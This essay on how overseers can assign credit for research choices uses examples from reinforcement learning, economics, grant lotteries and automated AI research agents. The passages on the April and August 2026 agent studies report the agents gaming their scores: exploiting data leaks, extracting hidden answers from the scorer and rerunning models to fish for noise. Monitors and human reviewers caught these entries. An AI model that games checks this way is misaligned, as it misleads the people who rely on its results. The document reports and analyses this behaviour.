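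The difference reward works well where the overseer can replay events and most of the randomness affects every option alike. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) uses a simulator in which eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a spreading fire. It can replay any moment with one agent's action removed and the same random events. When all agents shared one team reward, the average burn score, a measure of how much of the map burned and for how long, was 26.6%. When each agent was rewarded for the difference its own action made in that step, the average was 20.9%, and the score was lower in all eight pairs of runs.

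### Three substitutes for the missing history

Nobody can replay a research programme, so the overseer has to estimate the second term. One way is to train a model on past decisions to predict the result of each option. The credit for a choice is then its predicted value minus the average predicted value of all the options, weighted by how often the researcher picks each. This is the same calculation as in the last column of the table, with estimates in place of true values. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes the averaging as a way to avoid choosing a default option, because choosing one can be problematic.

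Moghaddasi tested four trained predictors of this kind against the replays. Their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the team's overall result, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, just as they had before training. Agents trained on this credit did no better than agents with the shared reward.

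The same reason applies to research. The predictor has results only for the actions that agents took, and many different values for the other actions fit those results equally well. If hardly any laboratories in the data picked B, a funder's model could predict very accurately which laboratories will do well and still be useless for deciding whether a laboratory should have picked B.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) works backward from a result to the probability that a particular choice came before it. Let π be the probability that the researcher makes a choice, and h the probability that they made it, given the result. If h equals π, the result carries no information about the choice. Otherwise, the ratio h/π is the weight to give the result when valuing that choice.

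For the researcher with the usual mix from the table, only B can produce a payoff of 20, so after such a payoff h is 1, π is 0.2 and the ratio is 5. This payoff occurs in 2% of all the researcher's projects, and 0.02 × 5 × 20 = 2.0, which is B's true value. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a variant in which the credit is 1 − π/h, or 0.8 here. The credit B receives depends heavily on how finely the overseer records results. If the overseer records only whether a project succeeded, then 73% of the successes come from A and 3% from B, and B's ratio drops to 0.16.

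The comparison with the researcher's usual habits substitutes for the missing history, but estimating h requires a long record. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this requirement by putting the known outcome in a language model's prompt and relying on the model's general knowledge to identify the actions that led to it. An overseer could do something similar with the history of a discovery. But the model would probably have learned from accounts by people who already knew the outcome, and it might credit whatever those accounts made famous.

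The remaining substitute is the rollout, a run of the task from some intermediate point to the end. The overseer runs many rollouts from just before a step and many from just after it, and sets the step's reward to the rise in the average result. Suppose some early work on B raises its chance of success from 10% to 15%. The reward for that work is 0.05 × 20 = 1.0, and the researcher receives it even if B later fails. But by the formula used earlier for comparing directions, reliably detecting a rise of that size takes about 680 rollouts from each point. Moghaddasi had the same problem in a far simpler setting, where the results were still too noisy to rank an agent's options after 256 replays of each action.

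Rollouts are much more practical for language models, because the text so far determines the state and a computer can restore it exactly. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), one model does preliminary thinking and another solves the problem. The thinker's reward is the pair's result minus the solver's result alone. The solver's solo attempt must not depend on what the thinker wrote, and the proof in *COSAC* relies on the same condition. All of these substitutes use later results in some way, so an overseer who follows MONA could not use them as approval.

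### Why exploration needs its own credit

Some research produces only information about what to do next. An overseer who traces results back to choices can easily undervalue such research, because the information helps only in later attempts, which someone else may make.

Suppose nobody knows whether B can work. There is a 50% chance that it works one time in five and a 50% chance that it never works, so its overall chance of success is still 10%. A pilot study would show which is true, but it costs 0.5 and produces nothing else, so judged on its own result it is worth −0.5.

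If only one project will follow, the pilot isn't worth doing. Without it, the researcher picks B and expects 2.0. With it, the researcher picks B in the half of cases where it is worth 4.0 and otherwise falls back on A at 0.9. That averages 2.45, or 1.95 after subtracting 0.5 for the pilot. If two projects will follow, the pilot is worth doing, because the researcher expects 4.4 with it and 4.0 without it. The pilot's finding can be the same in both cases, so its own record doesn't show whether running it was a good decision.

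Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent across many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly, has the same problem. The agent gets several episodes in each new task, and it may do best by using the early ones to explore. A method called E-RL² sets the reward for the exploratory episodes to zero during training and credits the agent's actions in them with the returns of the later episodes. The agent then has no reason to avoid an exploratory move just because it scores badly. It also has no reason to limit its exploration, since the 0.5 deducted for the pilot would drop out of the calculation, so somebody has to cap the number of exploratory episodes.

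Training exploration on later returns is slow, because an agent gets no reward for finding information it can't yet use, and it can't learn to use information it hasn't found. DREAM, another method, trains the two skills separately. It first gives the agent an identifier for each training task, so that the agent can learn what information it needs to do well. It then rewards exploration for finding that information. This requires training tasks that the designers can already tell apart, and a funder choosing among untried directions has no such identifiers. DREAM might still work for training a research agent on old problems whose answers are known.

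### What delay costs

The standard way to study delay mathematically is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of K options and sees only the result of the one it picked. The learner's regret is the total reward it would have received by always picking the single best option, minus the total reward it did receive.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that the effect of delay on regret depends on whether the options' values can change over time. In a stochastic problem, where each option's results come from a fixed distribution, delay adds a roughly fixed amount to the regret, because the learner makes some extra choices before the first results arrive. The loss from those choices matters less as time goes on. In an adversarial problem, where each option's value can change arbitrarily, delay multiplies the regret.

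Their method for the adversarial case is to run several copies of an ordinary learner in rotation, so that each copy waits for its last result before it chooses again. If at most G results are outstanding at any time, and f(n) bounds the regret over n choices without delay, then the regret with delay is at most

(G + 1) × f(n / (G + 1))

A laboratory that makes two major choices a year and waits five years for each result has a G of 10. The bound f typically grows with the square root of n, so the delay multiplies the bound by √11, or about 3.3.

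Joulani and colleagues didn't know whether this was the best possible bound when the learner sees only the result of its own choice, and later work improved it. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) reports that with K options and a fixed delay of d rounds, the best achievable regret over T rounds grows like √((K + d)T), ignoring logarithmic factors. With three options and a delay of ten rounds, that is about 2.1 times the regret without delay.

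Esposito and colleagues also asked when early signs help. In their model, the learner sees one of S intermediate states right after each choice, and the final loss depends only on that state. If the link between states and losses is stable, the regret grows like √((K + min(S, d))T). An overseer who sorts young projects into four states, from "abandoned" to "very promising", would face about 1.5 times as much regret as with no delay. If the link can change arbitrarily, the early signs don't improve the worst case.

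Research probably lies between the two extremes, because the value of a direction changes as other people publish, but rarely in the worst possible way. These results are hard to apply mainly because they assume the same K options come up every time.

### Predicting late results from early ones

Economists have a practical version of the same idea. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into a prediction of a result that arrives years later. They use two sets of data. An older one records early measures and final results, and from it they estimate the index,

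index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

where Y is the final result, S the early measures and X the background characteristics. The other set comes from an experiment that is too recent to have final results. They calculate the index for everyone in it, and the difference in the average index between the treated and untreated groups is the estimated long-run effect.

Suppose past projects with a strong result after two years were eventually worth 10 on average, and the others 1. If a new way of choosing directions raises the share of strong two-year results from 20% to 30%, the long-run gain estimated from the index is 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9 per project.

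The key assumption, surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the final result only through the early measures. A second assumption, comparability, is that the same early measures predict the same final result in the new data as in the old. Treatment assignment in the experiment must also be as good as random, given the background characteristics. The two sets of data can't confirm these assumptions, because nobody in them has both a recorded treatment and a final result.

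Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of results from four places. They hid the long-term results for Riverside, hid who had received training in the other three places, and tried to recover Riverside's nine-year effect. An index built from the first six quarters of results came close. For average employment, its standard errors were also 35% smaller than those of the estimate using the full nine years, because the index leaves out later variation unrelated to the programme.

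The index can stop predicting the later result once somebody starts to optimise it. In an example from the paper, clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases, but a clickbait advertisement raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Teaching to the test raises exam scores in a similar way. If researchers learn that two-year results decide their funding, they may choose easier benchmarks to get more of them, and the true gain could be zero instead of the predicted 0.9. Using several early measures makes this harder, since a researcher has to improve all of them at once.

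Confounding is a problem even if nobody games the early results. A strong laboratory tends to get good results both early and late, which makes the early results look more important than they are. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that ignoring confounding leads to overestimates, and that a change can raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention.

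Online platforms have the most experience with tracing late results back to a choice, because many run over 10,000 experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities agreed at a workshop that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content. When Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

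The workshop participants also described "metric gaming". For example, a platform might find that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60 and then send everyone a notification every seven days, after which the first no longer predicts the second. Simple indices often did well, but the participants concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. Many platforms, they said, have too few of these experiments to learn an index from, and a research funder has far fewer.

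Optimising early results directly can waste effort, even over a short horizon. In the field test in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy tuned to revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo on long-term results. An index of early measures recovered the effect on 18-month revenue much better. An overseer who has to act early should therefore reward projects for the long-term results that their early results predict, and keep checking those predictions against some projects that run to the end.

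### Nine agents and a fast score

The April 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues is the clearest demonstration so far of what outcome-based supervision can do when results come quickly. The research problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong AI model only on a weaker model's judgements, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

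Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat-preference data, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, proposing ideas, running experiments, and sharing findings and code. Their best method scored 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Because the agents worked far more hours than the two people and could invent methods as well as tune them, the comparison mainly shows what can be achieved by spending that much on agents.

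People still had a light influence on the choice of direction, by giving each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine agents without assigned starting points soon crowded into a few approaches and made slower progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. More detailed guidance made agents do worse in development runs, whether it was a fixed workflow or a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded principled but didn't work.

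After the successes in unpromising directions, Wen and colleagues think it is debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity, if taste means only that the chosen directions turn out well. That is a reasonable conclusion when each training run takes less than two hours and a server returns the score. Their agents could try the alternatives, repeat runs that might have been lucky, and get the results the same day. If each project took five years, nobody could try enough directions to make up for not judging which ones to pursue.

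The development runs also showed a weakness of judging ideas by score alone. An evolutionary search that kept or dropped ideas by score would abandon a whole direction after one run failed for a trivial technical reason. An agent that read the training logs could find the fault, fix it and sometimes get a strong result from the same idea.

The agents also hacked the reward by exploiting accidental patterns in the data that gave away answers, keeping the luckiest of many random runs, and in some cases extracting hidden answers from the scoring system. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and the agents found new ones after the team patched the environment. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, which required people to look at the methods as well as the scores.

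The best method carried over to data that the agents had not worked on, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding results worse. The team then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the result improved by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The team suspects that its simple way of reading the model's preferences was to blame. This single attempt is weak evidence that the methods can't scale, but a score of 0.97 on small models clearly wasn't a reliable early measure of how well a method would work at full scale.

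### The follow-up on ten alignment failures

In August 2026 a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, took on ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues give three reasons for choosing these problems. Public benchmarks already measure many of them, so success can be graded by outcome. Progress is slow mainly because people have to propose, run and check each fix. Automation is also comparatively safe here because benchmarks are used to judge whether a fix works, whereas on hard-to-supervise tasks, as Bowkis and colleagues warn, an agent's errors could go unnoticed because human judgement is flawed. The last reason depends on how good the benchmarks are, and Chen and colleagues themselves describe them as proxies.

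For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training time per method. The score was the geometric mean of the improvement on three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. Agents never saw the test questions, and another benchmark was hidden from them entirely. They also had to write a short paper on each method before seeing any result, and a monitoring model had to approve the code. The study therefore combined rewards for results with some supervision of the process.

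The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise, which fits Athey and colleagues' argument for using several early measures.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports a 20% margin over the best human idea on deception. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it somewhat.

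The study's most relevant result for an overseer is that 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose for themselves. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. This seems to conflict with the April finding that assigned directions helped a lot. But the August agents began with a shared survey of the literature, and they may not have needed help choosing a direction because the survey already pointed to approaches that had worked for earlier researchers. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique.

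Another test gives a rough idea of how much exploration helped. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents read one another's findings, the agents closed 17.1% of the sycophancy gap, down from 23.3%. Each condition was run only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but an agent's failed attempts probably helped the others.

A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model to try to get a higher score through noise. None of the 39 was among the methods the study reported, though the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

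Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit produced a result soon after each of more than 50 attempts. But Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, and researchers to need many long runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment research would then improve more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

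## Running or randomising the alternatives

Only the directions that somebody funded have results, however carefully an overseer divides the credit for them. Researchers in machine learning call this the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues drew attention to it in 2017, in work on comparing algorithms with human decision-makers whose decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives two examples. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how well a candidate works only after hiring them.

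The gaps would do less harm if they were random, but overseers often act on information that nobody writes down. A reviewer may have heard that a team is about to split up. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats a similar case, in which a judge sees things about a defendant that are missing from the data. The analyst can then work out only a range for how well another rule would have done. A single answer requires assuming that, among cases that look the same on paper, whether the outcome was seen is unrelated to what it would have been. It also requires overlap, which means that every kind of case had some real chance of selection.

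Standard statistical corrections for biased samples often fail here even when nobody has hidden information, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. In research funding, a common reason is probably a lack of overlap between the kinds of proposals that are funded and rejected. If every reviewer rejects a certain kind of proposal, there are no funded examples of it to give extra weight to.

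Sometimes existing decisions already contain some of the randomness needed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that similar cases often go, almost at random, to people with different standards. One panel might have funded a proposal that another turned down. A funder could therefore look at the extra projects its more lenient panels approved to see what the strict ones were missing, but it would learn nothing about proposals that every panel rejects.

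An overseer can do better by choosing at random with recorded probabilities. A random draw isn't affected by rumours about the team, and every option in it could be chosen, so both assumptions hold by design. The best argument for randomising is that it produces real results for options the overseer would otherwise have rejected.

### Estimating what another rule would have earned

The standard tool for using such records is the inverse-propensity estimator. Suppose an overseer has made n decisions. In decision t they picked option a(t), which had a known probability p(a(t)), and it paid y(t). The estimated average payoff of some other rule, which would pick each option with probability q, is

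V(q) = (1/n) × Σ [q(a(t)) / p(a(t))] × y(t)

Each result is weighted by q(a)/p(a), where p(a) is the probability that the old rule picks option a and q(a) is the probability that the new rule does. A result therefore counts for more if the new rule would pick that option more often than the old one did. The estimate of the new rule's value is right on average because option a turns up with probability p(a), which cancels the p(a) in the weight, so the option contributes q(a) times its true value.

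Suppose the overseer picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and wants to estimate the average result of always picking B. Results from A and C get a weight of zero, and results from B get a weight of 1/0.3, or 3.33, so a success with B counts as 66.7 instead of 20. The overseer picks B and it succeeds in 3% of decisions (0.3 × 0.1), so the estimate averages 0.03 × 66.7 = 2.0, which is B's true value. The variance for one decision is 0.03 × 66.7² − 2.0², or about 129, so the standard error after 500 decisions is √(129/500), or about 0.51.

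| Rule | True value | Standard error after 500 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Always B | 2.0 | 0.51 |
| Always C | 0.75 | 0.10 |

The estimate for B rests on about 15 successes, and each one moves it by 0.13. With 11 successes the overseer would put B at about 1.5, and with 19 at about 2.5. The estimated gap between B and A is 1.1 on average with a standard error of 0.52, so even 500 decisions would only just separate them in a typical case. Most of this error comes from the variation in B's results rather than from the estimator, since a plain average of the roughly 150 runs of B in those 500 decisions would have a standard error of 0.49. Randomising removes the bias in the record but doesn't reduce that variation.

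Rarer, larger successes make B's value harder to estimate. If B yielded 200 one time in a hundred, it would still be worth 2.0, but the standard error would rise to 1.6 and there would be a 22% chance of seeing no success in 500 decisions. Seldom trying B has a similar effect. If B's probability in the draw is 0.02 instead of 0.3, the standard error is 2.0, as large as the value being estimated. So a funder that expects most of its value to come from a few very large successes can learn the least from its own records, even if it randomises perfectly.

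Choosing at random earns 1.2 per decision on average, against 2.0 for always picking B, so an overseer who would always have picked B loses 400 units of value over 500 decisions. But an overseer who would always have picked A gains 0.3 per decision. People with poor judgement therefore lose little by randomising, and most of us don't know how good our judgement is.

One advantage of randomising is that the overseer can test many rules on the same record. They can also use the 500 decisions to estimate how well they would have done by following a particular reviewer, or by funding whatever an AI model ranked first, even if that model didn't exist when they made the decisions. This works as long as the new rule picks only options that had some chance of being chosen in the original draw.

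### Lotteries for research grants

Some research funders already choose partly by lot. Usually reviewers first decide which proposals are good enough, and the funder then draws lots among those. 冯 (2026) writes in *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局*, a Chinese report on a *Nature* feature, that more than a dozen funders use or have tested some version of this. The Swiss National Science Foundation's version is the mildest. Since 2022 it has used a statistical model to give each application a range of plausible ranks, and it draws lots among applications too close to the funding line to separate. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has put every acceptable application for its exploratory grants into a draw since 2013. Some German schemes hold the draw first, and the winners may then submit a full proposal.

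Funders mostly adopt lotteries for fairness and to save reviewers' time. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* (2026) points out that reviewers put a lot of work into ranking proposals they end up considering equally fit for funding. A lottery also creates a comparison group, which makes it relevant to supervising research choices.

The Volkswagen Foundation ran the comparison that bears most directly on reviewers' judgement. Its "Experiment!" scheme for risky ideas funded 183 of over 5,000 applications between 2013 and about 2020. In the lottery version, the jury picked some projects, and a draw picked others from the proposals the jury considered fundable. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), a summary of a talk by one of the foundation's programme directors, reports that the two groups had very similar publications, patents, later funding and careers.

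This suggests that the jury's favourites were not much better than the other acceptable proposals on ordinary measures, but it is weak evidence about breakthroughs. Suppose the 183 grants had been split evenly, and each of the jury's choices had a 10% chance of a breakthrough, compared with 5% for each of the lottery's. We would expect about nine breakthroughs from the jury's choices and four or five from the lottery's, but a gap that large would turn up about one time in five even if the two groups were equally good.

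*The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compared New Zealand applicants who won the funding draw with those who lost it, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received citations at 1.06 times the rate (0.79 to 1.43). The true effect on publications could be a loss of a third or a gain of more than a third. Some losers may also have found money elsewhere, in which case the comparison understates the effect of funding. Because the study compares getting this grant with not getting it, the result concerns the value of the money and doesn't show whether the council should have backed different topics.

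The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas scheme gives up to €175,000 for two years to projects that are likely to fail. Reviewers don't see applicants' names, and a lottery decides some of the awards. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) evaluated the scheme in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*. Funded researchers' work became more novel than that of unfunded applicants, as measured by unusual combinations of fields. Citations also varied more than for the fund's ordinary grants, as one would hope if the scheme were funding more directions like B. The report puts follow-on funding at €47.5 million, against €16.3 million spent, but the same people might have won some of that money anyway.

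*Funding high-risk research*, Vingre's own account of the evaluation, also reports that with the lottery, an applicant's past citations mattered less for success and signs of novelty mattered more. A draw should reduce the influence of citations, but the increased influence of novelty is odd, because a fair draw can't favour novel proposals over conventional ones. Perhaps the jury let more unusual proposals into the pool once it no longer had to rank them. The result could also be noise, since few applications reached the draw and the evaluators call the lottery results indicative.

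The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has enough applicants for a better test. It began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022. British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications per round rose from about 600 to over 1,100, that around 60% pass the quality check and enter the draw, and that the trial will now run to 2028. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications. If the usual share passed the check, about 480 acceptable applicants lost by chance alone in that one year, more than five times the whole New Zealand sample. There are no research results yet. The Academy extended the trial partly because the grants last up to two years, so three years was too short to collect the outcomes. Each grant is worth at most £10,000,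 so the effects may be small.

None of these lotteries shows how the proposals that reviewers reject would have turned out, and an overseer would look for a dismissed B among those proposals. To find out, a funder would have to give rejected proposals a small chance of funding too. If that chance were 2%, each success among them would count fifty times in the estimate, which would again make the estimate noisy.

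### Running every proposal

When experiments need few enough resources, the overseer can run all of them instead of choosing at random. In October 2026, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) ran all 415 experiments that AI agents had proposed, including those the agents ranked last.

Kanke gave six models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3) seven recent papers on language processing, along with their code. The papers came out in August and September, so there was little follow-up work to copy. Each model worked on each paper twice, once as a single researcher and once as a team of two proposers, a critic and a lead. Each time, it proposed five small experiments meant to indicate whether a direction deserves further work. One attempt produced nothing because the provider refused the requests, which left 83 sets of five proposals.

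For every experiment, the agent chose a number to measure and a passing threshold. Once the plans were fixed, it estimated each experiment's probability of passing and ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. Another AI system, which did not see the ranking or the forecasts, then had up to 45 minutes to carry out each experiment on one machine with a single graphics processor. It carried out 412 of the 415. Two models searched the literature for close earlier work. Three auditing models judged whether each experiment was valid and followed its plan, and rated its research value from 0 to 3.

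The auditors and literature searchers together found 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Three reviewing models judged that only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. Most proposals extended the paper in fairly predictable ways or checked its claims, and about 5% opened a new direction.

The agents were not very good at choosing among their own ideas. Their top choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that the agent wrote down first did about as well. The top choice matched the auditors' 3 percentage points more often (95% interval −8 to 15), and it was the same as the first one written down in 47% of sets. The top choices were also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new, so an overseer who ran only those would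 have missed about four-fifths of the experiments that met all three criteria.

The agents tended to prefer experiments that were likely to pass their thresholds. Their first choice passed in 47% of sets and their last choice in 29%. This looks like the preference for A over B, although passing is a poor measure of an experiment's value. When a sound experiment missed its threshold, the reviewers found the evidence informative half the time, usually because it counted against the hypothesis. When a sound experiment passed, they found the evidence inconclusive 20% of the time.

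How often a model's experiments passed also depended on how strict its criterion was. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the whole margin of error to clear the threshold, and 25% of their sound experiments passed. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 usually required only the measured value to clear it, and 52% of theirs passed. On one paper, four sets of experiments included a test of the same claim, and the reviewers read all four results as support. Three of the tests required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. Rewarding researchers for passing their own tests would therefore bring back the problem of the easy benchmark.

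Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a miss), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, against 0.240 for a forecast that used only the pass rate on the other papers. A fresh copy of the same model that read only the paper and the five plans scored just 0.006 worse than the agents, and the interval for that difference included zero. Searching the literature and reading the code therefore didn't measurably help the agents predict the results.

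AI models made all the quality judgements, and there was no human baseline. In a check on one paper, the auditors caught 8 of 10 planted defects and raised no false alarms on the originals. But they agreed with each other only moderately about research value and poorly about whether an experiment had followed its plan. They also knew the results when they rated value, and they ranked passing experiments higher. Because the agents favoured likely passes too, some of their advantage over a random pick may reflect a shared preference rather than insight into what was worth doing.

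Each set ran only once. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run regardless, and they might have ranked them more carefully if the ranking had decided which ones ran. I would not conclude much about research taste in general from experiments this small. A good score meant that three models rated the result of less than an hour's computing highly, and nobody ran the larger studies that the small ones were supposed to justify.

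The low cost, though, is a very strong reason to run everything at this scale. Proposing and running a set of five experiments cost about $15 for a single agent and $24 for a team. At three to five dollars per experiment, an overseer hardly needs to know beforehand which one is best.

### Training on batches of results

An overseer who runs everything can also use the results to train whatever proposes the ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si and colleagues built a system that tested large batches of AI-generated ideas about how to train language models and fed the measured results back to the models that had produced the ideas. An evolutionary search, which keeps building on the best-scoring ideas so far, found methods that beat the standard ones. Reinforcement learning raised the average quality of the ideas but not that of the best ones, because the model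 settled on simple ideas.

That failure is easy to reproduce with A and B. A batch of eight ideas like B has a 43% chance of containing none that work, and A then looks far better. After training on a few such batches, a model can stop proposing ideas like B before it has seen one succeed, and it then gets no more evidence about them. Running every proposal doesn't fix this, because ideas like B are no longer among the proposals.

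### Crowding among research agents

Agents working in parallel tend to choose the same alternatives, even though between them they could try many. On one of Kanke's papers, about a method for faster text generation, the four larger models all wrote down the same check first, both alone and in teams. Anthropic's agents also concentrated on a few approaches when they had no assigned starting points.

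The loss from crowding can be large. If B works or fails because of some fact about the world, ten agents who all pursue B still have a 10% chance of success between them. Ten agents on ten unrelated directions, each as likely to succeed as B, have a 65% chance of at least one success. If nine of the ten directions had only half of B's chance, that chance would still be 43%.

*Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) describes a test in which 120 AI agents each chose their own AI safety project. Roughly 119 of the 7,140 possible pairs of agents chose the same project, about as many as if each agent had picked at random from 60 equally likely projects. When the same agents used a weighted random draw, about 8 pairs matched, which is equivalent to picking from about 890 projects.

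To make the draw, an agent divides its field into 5 to 10 options and lists a few example projects under each. It weights the options by how much promising work they contain, then uses a real random number generator to pick one. It repeats this within the chosen option until it reaches a single project. The agent's judgement still matters because it sets the weights. When agents listed the options and then took their favourite, their choices were not clearly more spread out than those of agents with no help, so the extra spread came from the random draw.

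Fantl and his colleagues could not measure how much is lost when an agent gives up its top choice, but there is some evidence that variety helps. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* that research agents performed better when their ideas were more diverse. However, their agents worked on problems that could be scored quickly, and choosing at random is riskier for a laboratory whose projects are slow.

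The procedure also records probabilities, which the inverse-propensity estimator needs. If an agent reaches a project through three draws with probabilities 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2, it had a 1.5% chance of choosing that project. An overseer who kept these probabilities for thousands of agents could later estimate how well other ways of choosing would have worked. Because the chances are so small, the estimates would be useful for broad areas but nearly useless for single projects.

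### Cheap pilots and expensive directions

The main objection to this approach is that the alternatives an overseer can practically run are rarely the ones they most need to know about. A forty-five-minute run on one processor can show whether a decoding trick works on a small model, but not whether a ten-year programme in materials science would have been better than the one the laboratory chose.

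Starting every large direction with a pilot helps less than it seems to. Suppose a pilot passes 80% of the time if the direction would eventually work and 30% of the time if it wouldn't. B's pilot then passes 35% of the time. A pass raises B's chance of working from 10% to 23%, which makes B worth 4.6. A failure lowers the chance to 3% and B's worth to 0.6, so the overseer does better to switch to A. Choosing this way yields about 2.19 on average, against 2.0 with no pilot, so the pilot is worth running only if the resources it uses are worth less than 0.19.

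The overseer also has to interpret the pilots correctly. A's pilot passes 75% of the time, so if the overseer tries both and only one passes, it will be A more than five times as often as B. An overseer who funds whichever direction did well in its pilot will therefore mostly fund A. To avoid this, they have to consider how much each direction would be worth if it worked, which the pilot doesn't measure. They still have to judge the reasons for choosing each direction, though with somewhat better information.

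Pilots can also bring back the selective labels problem. If only the directions with promising pilots go on to full studies, nobody learns what the others would have achieved, or whether the pilots predict anything. Kanke makes this point about an earlier system that ran only its best-supported hypotheses in full. The remedy is to continue a random sample of the failed pilots at full scale. In the example, the overseer would lose only about 0.02 per decision on average by continuing one in ten of B's failed pilots. But about 3% of the continued projects would succeed, so the overseer would have to complete more than 300 to see ten successes.

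## Delegating the choice within limits

Few overseers have the resources to complete 300 projects with failed pilots just to find out how accurate the pilots were. Overseers can avoid much of this work by not ruling on individual choices. They can set limits, such as a budget, a field or a minimum standard, and let the researcher choose within them. Or they can pick someone they trust and judge that person's work over many years.

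The best reason to delegate is that the researcher usually knows more. A review panel sees one proposal, while the person who wrote it may have considered ten and knows which the laboratory could carry out. Each ruling also takes time and gives the panel another chance to reject a direction like B because the panel underestimates its odds of success. The Volkswagen Foundation's lottery and Anthropic's experiment with vague starting points also suggest that there is little evidence that detailed control helps.

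The researcher may want something different from the overseer, such as a quick paper or a reason to keep using familiar equipment. Economists and computer scientists have calculated how much an overseer loses from this difference, and under certain conditions the loss is surprisingly small.

### Which projects to permit

Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, consider an overseer who can inspect the project a researcher chooses but can't see which other projects were available. In the simplest version, the overseer pays no bonuses and only announces in advance which projects are allowed. The example that prompted the model was a competition authority that rules on a merger without knowing which other mergers the firm could have proposed.

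An overseer who permits every project that is better than nothing will usually be too lenient. Suppose a researcher can always do project A, worth 0.9 to the overseer, and can sometimes do project B, worth 2.0, but prefers A. If the overseer permits both, the researcher picks A. If the overseer bans A, the overseer gets 2.0 when B is available and nothing otherwise. Banning A is therefore the better policy if B is available more than 45% of the time, even though A is better than nothing.

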